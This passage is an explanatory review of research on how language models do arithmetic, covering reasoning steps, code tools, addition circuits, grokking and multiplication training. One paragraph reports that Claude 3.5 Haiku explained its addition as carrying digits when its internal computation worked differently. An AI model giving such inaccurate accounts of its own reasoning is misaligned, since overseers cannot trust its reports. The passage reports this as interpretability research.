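A model that writes out its steps can record each carry, so it doesn't have to work out the whole sum at once. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on number problems with different amounts of reasoning. With thinking set to minimal, the model got 92.5 percent right at ordinary lengths and 63.4 percent at longer ones. With thinking set to high, it got 86.4 and 85.0 percent. The extra reasoning nearly removed the gap between short and long inputs, but it used 21 times as many tokens and slightly lowered accuracy at ordinary lengths.

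Ni also reports 76.6 and 40.2 percent for GPT-5.4, and 82.2 and 50.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores, from August 2026, combine 44 tasks such as comparing fractions, counting digits and doing arithmetic, so they don't measure addition alone. The preprint still contains a reminder to verify one of its references, which is a reason to wait until its figures are confirmed.

Written steps help a model little if it can't carry them through. In a pilot test for *Don't Train It, Write It*, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B got 15 percent of fifteen-digit sums right with written steps. It got no twenty-digit sums right, and in 19 of 20 cases it reached the 1,536-token limit without answering.

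Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, examined whether writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer. He compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model released at several stages of training, on sums of two, four and six digits. Only the last version, which had been through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, did significantly better with steps than without them, by 6.2 points. The comparison leaves out sums that a model failed to finish, and the last version's gain was not significantly larger than the first version's.

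Dalton then gave each version the steps that another had written. Steps from the last version led to more correct answers in all three, so the improvement came from what the model wrote and not only from how it used the text. He also hid parts of the last version's own work from it. Hiding the sentence that used a carry made little difference, probably because the sentence before it usually stated the same carry. Hiding both sentences changed the digit in that column more often than hiding two random sentences did. Other digits changed as well, so the effect wasn't limited to the carry. Still, these steps influenced the answer, unlike most of the states that Qwen3-32B wrote for Barman and colleagues.

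### Calculators and code

Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, and it usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition instead of adding the numbers itself. This was the only version whose accuracy did not fall sharply as the numbers grew. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly.

The combined system has a semantic model of addition, because the software that runs the code carries out the rule. The language model only has to recognize that the question calls for addition, copy both numbers into the code and copy back the result. For this reason Ni recommends code for calculations in finance, engineering and medicine. A good score when the model can run code is evidence that the product is reliable, but not that its language model can add.

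As of December 2026, there appear to be no published scores for plain addition of long numbers by the leading models released since GPT-5. Newer results for these models cover multiplication, nested operations and mixed number tasks. AI systems of this period prove research theorems, which shows that they can sustain long, exact arguments. However, a system can do that with written steps and software and still be unreliable at adding two 100-digit numbers without them.

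## What do large language models do inside when they add?

The language models that researchers have studied add short numbers by working out several partial facts about the sum at once, such as its rough size and its last digit, and combining them. The main studies did not find column addition. Researchers disagree about whether the models' method is an algorithm. Most of the evidence comes from numbers of up to three digits and from models released between 2021 and 2024.

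### How researchers find a circuit

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds something to these lists. Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, for example from the 36 in "36+59=" to the equals sign. Neurons then work on the information at a single token. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the current input. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out a particular computation, and researchers use three main techniques to find one.

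The simplest way to test whether a part of the model matters for addition is to switch it off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model then fails on sums it used to get right, the part mattered for those sums.

Another method is to swap activations between prompts. A researcher runs a model on "21 + 17 =" and records the activations. She then runs it on "226 − 68 =", but replaces the activation of one part of the model with that part's recorded activation. If the model's probability for 158 falls and its probability for 38 rises, that part helps determine the answer.

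The third technique is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity such as the last digit of the sum from the model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe might be doing the addition itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested for this possibility in Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers. Their probes could read the digits of both input numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy at layer 5, but could read the first digit of the sum reliably only in much later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have been able to read that digit as soon as they could read the inputs.

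### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used all three techniques on four open models. They report mainly on Llama 3 8B, which treats every number up to 999 as a single token. It needed only six of its attention heads for addition. Three of these copied the first number, the plus sign and the second number to the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer.

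About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, did most of this work. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for many pairs of numbers and found that most responded to simple patterns:

- a range, such as a result between 150 and 180
- a remainder, such as an even first number
- a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place
- two equal numbers

Many of these neurons also raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 raises the score of every result from 150 to 180. If other neurons do the same for results ending in 8, and others for results from 140 to 160, only 158 gets all three increases, even though no single neuron favors it over every other result.

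An automated test matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, and fell less on other prompts. The remaining neurons still supported the right answer, which helps explain why the drop wasn't larger. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to fit each prompt, brought accuracy close to zero.

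On average, more heuristic neurons matched the prompts the model got wrong than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on human judgement, because they looked for patterns that people would recognize. It was also fairly lenient, since a neuron counted as a match if 60 percent of the prompts it responded to most strongly fitted the pattern.

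### Numbers as clock hands

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, but described what they found as an algorithm. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

They found that the models store a number a as a combination of a straight line and four circles, using the values

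a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. All numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with T = 10, and all even numbers share a position on the circle with T = 2.

Addition then works like turning the hand of a clock. Researchers first found this method in small networks trained only on modular addition. On a dial with ten marks, 36 puts the hand at 6, and adding 59 moves it nine marks further, to 5. On a dial with 100 marks, 36 puts the hand at 129.6 degrees, and adding 59 turns it another 212.4 degrees, to 342 degrees, which is the mark for 95.

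The large dial would be enough for sums below 100 if the model could read it perfectly. But its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The marks are 36 degrees apart on the ten-mark dial, and odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of the two-mark dial, so these smaller dials can correct the error. Kantamneni and Tegmark also calculated that GPT-J would get less than 20 percent of sums below 100 right if it added numbers along a straight line alone. It actually gets more than 80 percent right.

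In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers. In a test, replacing the model's stored version of the first number with the values predicted by the helix formula had 86 percent of the effect of inserting the real activations, compared with 37 percent for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

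They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The helix for the sum also fitted Llama less well than it fitted the other two models. Llama was by far the most accurate of the three, so it may use other methods as well.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features affected one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

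*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a rough path and an exact path for adding 36 and 59. On the rough path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. A path of intermediate precision also contributed.

If the rough path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include each last digit exactly once.

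| What is known about the sum | Remaining possibilities |
|---|---|
| The tens digits of the two numbers are 3 and 5 | 80 to 98 |
| The sum also ends in 5 | 85 or 95 |
| The sum also lies between 88 and 97 | 95 |

Neither path has to record a carry, but the rough path must still depend partly on the units digits. Otherwise it could not rule out the other candidate, 85, which is the answer someone would get by forgetting to carry.

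The exact path relies on a memorized table of single-digit sums, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs one. A feature responds when a weighted total of its inputs is high enough. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four inputs and so have the same combined weighted total. So no feature can recognize "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the network first needs features for particular pairs.

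Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 made it answer 91, although 6 + 6 would have led to 92. Both interventions disrupted the last digit, but only the first result matched what a simple table would give.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers found the same features active as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do addition through a separate process. A model's explanation of its answer is therefore poor evidence of how it reached that answer.

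The same features also worked outside ordinary sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A stored link between the text "36+59=" and the answer 95 could not have this effect.

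Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are cases where it worked. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found similar features in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, including units for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. These units were among the model's ordinary neurons, whereas *Circuit Tracing* used a stand-in for Claude's neurons.

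### Adding six to August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its addition circuit for questions about the calendar and the clock. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it could in principle count directly on a twelve-month cycle.

The researchers showed this by swapping activations. When they moved the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model produced the expected number in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large. The model often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63 percent of the swaps from wrongly answered questions, it had computed the right number internally. In those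 cases, the mistake came after the addition, when the model converted the number to a month.

Much of the addition took place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer. These neurons formed groups that responded at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, much like the dials in the helix account. Two of them responded to whether the sum was odd or even. Switching those two off made the model more likely to give a number next to the correct one, as one would expect if the small dials correct errors on the large ones.

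This study also suggests how the model might combine two numbers. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities. On questions about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiplied a quantity that depended on the starting point by one that depended on the amount to add. The trigonometric identity requires such products, though Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons compute the identity. On plain sums, each quantity depended on both numbers.

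### Wrong by 10 or by 200

If a model combines a rough size with an exact last digit, its errors should often be exactly 10. As predicted, 45.7 percent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were too low by 10, and 27.9 percent were too high by 10. Forgotten carries don't seem to be the cause, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers too low by 10 were no more likely when the units column produced a carry. They suspect the errors arise in the step that turns the sum into an answer, since 85, 95 and 105 all have the same position on the ten-mark dial.

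Other errors are harder to explain as a poor estimate of the total. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, where models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The answer 633 is too low by 200, but its last two digits are right. When Levy and Geva gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

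They propose that the model stores each digit separately, on its own circle with ten positions. Their probes read all the digits of a number correctly 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. When they probed for digits in other bases, base 5 reached about 70 percent and none of the others exceeded 16 percent.

They then tested whether Llama uses these circles by turning one digit halfway round, which adds 5 and drops any carry. For example, this changes the 7 in 375 to a 2, so "375 + 0 =" should give 325. The model gave the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time and came close about half the time. Random replacement would succeed 0.1 percent of the time. The stored digits therefore affect the answer, but the model probably keeps the same information in other forms too.

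*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in addition and subtraction. The "modular" in its title refers to these separate groups. It concludes that language models do arithmetic "in a far more organized way than previously thought", but leaves to later work the question of how the separate results combine into an answer, which is where carries matter.

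### How much the circuits explain

Nikankin and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The resulting score, called faithfulness, is

F = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_all − S_none),

where S is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The subscripts refer to the model running with only the circuit intact, with no part intact and with every part intact. For addition in Llama 3 8B, F was 0.97. The other studies used different measures.

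| Study and model | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Kept six attention heads and all the neurons | Faithfulness of 0.97 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Kept about 1 percent of the neurons | 80 percent of prompts still correct |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from a helix formula | About 75 percent of the performance with the real values |
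| Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Switched off the 28 neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy fell from 95 to 24 percent |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Switched off all the other neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy fell from 95 to 86 percent |

The 75 percent from the helix formula is better evidence for a particular method than the highest figure, the faithfulness of 0.97, because it tests a description of what the neurons compute. The 0.97 shows where the addition takes place, but a circuit that includes all the neurons could be using heuristics, clock hands or something else. The 28 neurons in layer 18 don't explain addition by themselves, because the rest of the network was working normally around them. Anthropic's studies do not report a comparable figure for addition.

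### Heuristics or an algorithm?

The two main accounts overlap a lot. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account and a reading from the ten-mark dial in the other. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, though some features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit that description. They still conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Kantamneni and Tegmark call much the same kind of mechanism an algorithm because one formula describes many of its parts.

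In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan (2025) argues that Llama 3 8B adds in an ordered series of steps. Using probes, he could detect the form of the problem first, then the carries and the sum, and then the separate digits of the answer. The correct answer became the model's top choice only in the last third of its 32 layers. This order doesn't show that the model adds by columns, because a column method would need each carry before the next digit, and the carries and the sum both became fully detectable at around layer 19. Yan notes that his evidence is correlational, since he did not test whether the model used the information the probes detected.

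Some wrong answers look like slips in execution. Sun and colleagues could read the correct first digit of a sum from Gemma more than 90 percent of the time, even though the model got half of their test sums wrong. They think the model probably held partial, noisy information about the right answer but did not fully use it.

The evidence against a lookup table is clearer. Even a network that has to memorize some answers may do so without one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5 percent of which had random wrong answers. It learned to reproduce the wrong answers, but partway through the network, the correct first digit was still the leading candidate in about half of these cases, and the memorized digit in about 10 percent. The memorized digit took over in the last layer. Du and colleagues found that the network had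 memorized the wrong answers by slightly shifting the responses of neurons it already used for addition.

### A method that is exact on a limited range

A model can in principle get every sum in a range right by combining rough and exact facts. It could round each number to the nearest multiple of 5, look up the sum of the rounded numbers and combine it with the exact last digit. Each rounding is off by at most 2, so the rough sum is off by at most 4. This leaves nine candidates, only one of which has the correct last digit. For 36 + 59, the rough sum is 35 + 60 = 95 and the candidates are 91 to 99, of which only 95 ends in 5. The model would get all 10,000 two-digit sums right with 21 × 21 = 441 rough sums and 100 facts about last digits.

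Such a model arguably has the rule within that range. Column addition is only one way to add, and each of the model's steps gives a true fact about the quantities the digits stand for. But the method does not extend to longer numbers. Although the facts about last digits still work for three-digit numbers, the table of rough sums grows to 201 × 201 = 40,401 entries. Each further digit multiplies the number of entries by about 100, as with a complete table of answers.

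Clock hands scale better, since each extra digit may need only one more dial. But the model still has to learn each new dial, so it is like the 32-bit electronic circuit that fails Choi's criterion for knowing addition. Such a system is a semantic model of addition only for numbers up to a certain size. The real models do worse than the imaginary one even on two-digit sums, where GPT-J gets almost one in five wrong.

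Models show signs of such limits at the edge of the range. GPT-J's internal representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted their study to smaller numbers. When Feucht and colleagues moved a result from a month question into a sum, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit at all when it reasons about months.

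Llama splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, and Baeumel and colleagues found that it often makes mistakes when a carry passes through a column on its way from one token to the next. The circuits described here produce answers that fit in one token or concern only one digit, so they do not show how the model handles a carry between tokens.

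## When does training produce a network that computes the rule?

Training can produce a network that computes the rule when doing so takes less of the network's weight than storing the answers would. Whether it does depends largely on the number of training examples. The clearest example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Four-digit multiplication is harder, because a network trained in the ordinary way may never learn to compute the intermediate results that the rule needs.

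Modular addition on a clock with 113 hours has only 12,769 problems, so a tester can check them all, leaving no untried input on which a quus-like rule could differ from addition. A table could also hold that many answers, so researchers keep many of the problems out of training.

### Generalization long after memorization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the notation showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to work out the missing entries from the others, as in a Sudoku puzzle.

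In their most striking example, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted that half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, so a test at step 10,000 would have found little more than memorization. Its accuracy on the other half came close to perfect only near step one million. They called this late improvement "grokking".

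The delay depends on the amount of data. In a task on rearranging five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table needed 40 to 50 percent more steps for every 1 percent of the table removed from training. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training problems and on the others rose more closely together. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized, even with 95 percent of the table.

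### The algorithm in cosines and sines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the addition problems modulo 113. It generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They then examined its weights and activations and found that it added using the clock-hand method that other researchers later reported in large language models.

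The network turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If A and B are the angles for the two numbers, it finds the cosine of their total with the identity mentioned earlier,

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

and the sine with a similar one,

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

It then gives every possible answer, which has its own angle C, the score

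cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

This score is highest for the correct sum, because A + B − C is then zero or a whole number of turns.

An ordinary clock with k = 1 makes a simpler example. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.866) and 3 is at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). For 10 + 3, the calculation is:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
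| Cosine for the sum | 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 | 0.866 |
| Sine for the sum | −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Score for 1 o'clock | 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Score for 2 o'clock | 0.866 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Score for 7 o'clock | 0.866 × (−0.866) + 0.5 × (−0.5) | −1 |

The correct answer, 1 o'clock, scores highest, but 2 o'clock scores only a little lower. On a clock with 113 hours, a single value of k gives some wrong answers a score much closer to the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn. The network of Nanda and colleagues therefore added up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4.

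Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output increased its error substantially, while keeping only the parts the account predicts reduced the error by 70 percent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. These results are much stronger evidence for a particular algorithm than anyone has for addition in large language models, where a similar replacement kept about 75 percent of the performance.

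### Clocks and pizzas

The training data do not determine which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. The standard one learned the clock method, while the other, whose attention heads could not adjust to the input, learned a different method called the "pizza".

The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on the line that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

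This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, the centre of the clock, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle could be close together on another. With only one circle left intact, it got 32.8 percent of all problems right, and with three it got 91.4 percent.

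Both methods compute modular addition, so a network that uses either one can be a semantic model of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Similar mechanisms appear outside transformers that handle symbols. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures also generalized late and combined periodic features using the same kind of trigonometric identity.

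### Why the rule can replace the table

The mechanism behind the late improvement forms gradually, although the improvement itself looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network memorized its training problems during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism grew while accuracy on new problems stayed low. Finally, the network lost its memorized answers, and accuracy on new problems jumped.

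Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by the cost of each solution. Their networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training reduced the total

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_fit measures the error on the training problems, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The network can lower L_fit by becoming more confident in its correct answers, but this usually takes larger weights. Training therefore favours whichever mechanism produces the most confidence for a given size of weights.

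A table must store each new training problem, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow, while the rule already covers new problems and stays equally efficient. Above some critical number of examples, the rule should therefore be the more efficient solution. The network still memorizes first because it learns the table faster.

Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two effects that nobody had reported. If a network has learned the rule and then continues training on a small part of its data, the table becomes more efficient than the rule again, so the network should go back to memorizing. When the number of training examples is near the critical number, the two mechanisms should compete and leave the network with mediocre accuracy. Both effects appeared in their experiments. One network trained near the critical number improved late in training but reached only 83 percent accuracy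 on new problems.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed for generalization, but their division network, which took a million steps to generalize, was trained without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized only with weight decay or another form of regularization, meaning any measure that discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely. Some training methods may have a similar effect without an explicit penalty.

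The penalty also favours whichever mechanism fits the training problems with the smallest weights, and this may not be the rule a person has in mind. In modular addition, the problems left out of training are of the same kind as the others, so a mechanism with small weights that fits the training problems is likely to fit the rest. When adding two two-digit numbers, though, Shintani's network could always get the hundreds digit right by signalling a carry, and weight decay does not lead it to learn how to produce a hundreds digit of 5.

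### Which comes first, and whether more data helps

Recent experiments show that memorizing and rule learning can overlap and do not always come in the same order. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a grid of scores for matching two short strings of DNA letters. A fixed rule determines each score inside the grid from three neighbouring scores and the letters at that position.

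In one experiment, each answer was a grid with four random binary digits attached, which a network could only memorize because no rule predicts them. With few examples, the networks learned the grids and the random digits at a similar pace and did badly on new strings. With more examples, they learned the grids before the random digits, though the grids were much longer. They also began to solve new problems before they had memorized all the random digits, so a network doesn't have to finish memorizing its training examples before it starts to learn the rule.

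The networks learned the grids in the fewest steps with an intermediate number of examples and took longer with the largest sets. A possible explanation from So and colleagues is that small samples contain accidental patterns, such as a slight link between one input and the answer, which help the network start learning the rule. Larger samples even these out. In experiments with simpler rules, adding such patterns to the training data made the networks generalize faster, even though the test data did not contain them. With three-digit multiplication, however, more examples helped at first and then made little difference.

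In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) studied networks that generate new examples instead of answering questions. Each training picture had 36 black or white squares, divided into equal groups. The rule was that every group had to contain an even number of black squares. Wang, Finn and Liu recorded when a network's pictures began to follow this rule and when the network began to reproduce its training pictures.

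Learning the rule took about 1,000 steps for groups of two squares, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. No network learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The time before a network began to copy its training pictures did not depend on the rule. It was about

35 × N^1.14 steps,

where N is the number of training pictures, or roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096 pictures. A network therefore learns a rule only if it gets there before it starts copying. For groups of six, 2,048 pictures were too few, but 4,096 were enough.

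These networks learned the rule first and began copying with further training, the reverse of the order in modular addition. They had no weight decay, and a network trained to imitate a set of pictures can do so perfectly by reproducing them. Training for longer is therefore not a general way to make a network replace a table with a rule.

It is also uncertain how much of the rule these networks had learned. A group of four squares has only eight valid patterns, so a list of those eight would work as well as a rule about even numbers. Wang and colleagues found that the new pictures were mostly new combinations of groups from the training data. The networks may have used a small table for each group, much as column addition uses its 200 local facts.

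### A table that passes a test for an algorithm

Evidence from inside a network can mislead too. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* applied a common test for the trigonometric algorithm to a lookup table of 3,830 addition problems. The test filters out everything in a network's activity except the waves that depend on the sum a + b, then checks whether the answers are still correct. On problems outside its list, the table scored under 1 percent without the filter, as chance would predict, but 100 percent with it.

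The filter supplies the missing knowledge. Keeping all the waves that depend on a + b is mathematically the same as replacing the response z to each problem with an average:

(Pz)(a, b) = (1/113) × [z(a, b) + z(a + 1, b − 1) + … + z(a + 112, b − 112)].

Raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, so the filter averages over all 113 problems with the same answer. For 10 + 3, these include 11 + 2, 12 + 1, 13 + 0 and 14 + 112, which is also 13 on this clock. The table stores these problems as unrelated entries and holds about 34 of them on average. Each stored entry counts towards 13 and the missing ones add nothing, so the average gives 13.

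Keeping fewer frequencies does not solve the problem. The paper describes a slightly altered table that scores 100 percent when the filter keeps only one frequency and the constant part of the signal.

The control mainly weakens claims about when a mechanism first appears. In one run, filtered accuracy was already 95 percent when the unaltered network got only 0.3 percent of new problems right. The control doesn't refute what Nanda and colleagues concluded about their finished network, because that network solved new problems without any filter, which a table can't do. With the five frequencies removed, the network's error on the training problems also rose as the mechanism formed, whereas a table would still get those problems right.

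A fairer test leaves the network's activity unfiltered and trains a simple new readout on it, using only the training problems. These readouts solved 0.02 to 1.12 percent of new problems when the networks had memorized their examples but not yet generalized, and 99.4 to 100 percent once the networks had generalized.

The same readouts showed that a network can stop answering correctly while keeping most of the information it needs to do so. Several networks that had learned modular addition collapsed during further training. One fell to 0.93 percent accuracy on new problems, but a new readout still gave the right answer to every one. The damage in these networks was in the last step, which turns internal activity into an answer. In networks with a different design, it was in earlier steps, and new readouts recovered much less.

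### Learning to multiply

A network can turn modular multiplication into modular addition by representing each number as a power of a fixed number, so multiplication is not always harder for it than addition. Modulo 7, for example, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a trained transformer uses this method.

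Ordinary multiplication of long numbers has no such shortcut. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, about one in a thousand of all such products. A network given ordinary training on problems and answers got about 81 percent of the digits right but only about 1 percent of the whole products.

Long multiplication works column by column, starting from the right. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, the running sum for column k is

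ĉ_k = (sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k) + r_(k−1),

where r_(k−1) is the carry from the column before. The network should write the last digit of ĉ_k and carry the rest. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. In a product of four-digit numbers, a middle column may need all eight input digits and the carry from every column to its right.

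The researchers tried two other kinds of training. In one, the examples at first included written steps. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens of the steps, until only the problems and answers remained. In the other, the examples never included steps, but an extra training signal rewarded the network for making each running sum easy to read from its internal activity.

| Training | Whole products correct |
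|---|---|
| Problems and answers, 2 layers | about 1 percent |
| Problems and answers, 12 layers | about 1 percent |
| Written steps, gradually removed, 2 layers | 100 percent |
| Extra signal for running sums, 2 layers | 99 percent |

The network trained with written steps at first multiplied pairs of digits in its first layer and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collected the products for each column. Probes recovered the running sums far more accurately from this network than from the one with ordinary training. When the researchers changed an input digit, the middle digits of the ordinary network's answer did not change as they should.

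Two layers were therefore enough for a working method, but ordinary training did not find it. According to the paper, the network was stuck at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. The successful networks were also given more than the final products during training, since the written steps and the running sums both reveal part of the procedure.

The researchers chose four-digit numbers because these were the shortest on which ordinary training failed and removing the steps succeeded. GPT-5.5 now multiplies four-digit numbers correctly 98.5 percent of the time without writing any steps, so the UChicago Data Science Institute's claim that even state-of-the-art systems fail at this task is out of date.

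### Products longer than those in training

The networks that learned modular addition can't be given longer inputs, because the rule applies only to the numbers below the modulus and each of those already has its own symbol. Like an electronic circuit for 32-bit numbers, these networks handle every input in a fixed range and have no method for anything outside it.

Testing a network on longer numbers helps show whether it has learned the rule for multiplication, but *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* reports no such results. Other trained models have succeeded only on somewhat longer numbers. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained two language models on products of a single length, rewarding correct answers. The models often improved on nearby lengths but did much worse on much longer ones. The better model, trained on four, five or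 six digits, improved on products of up to nine digits.

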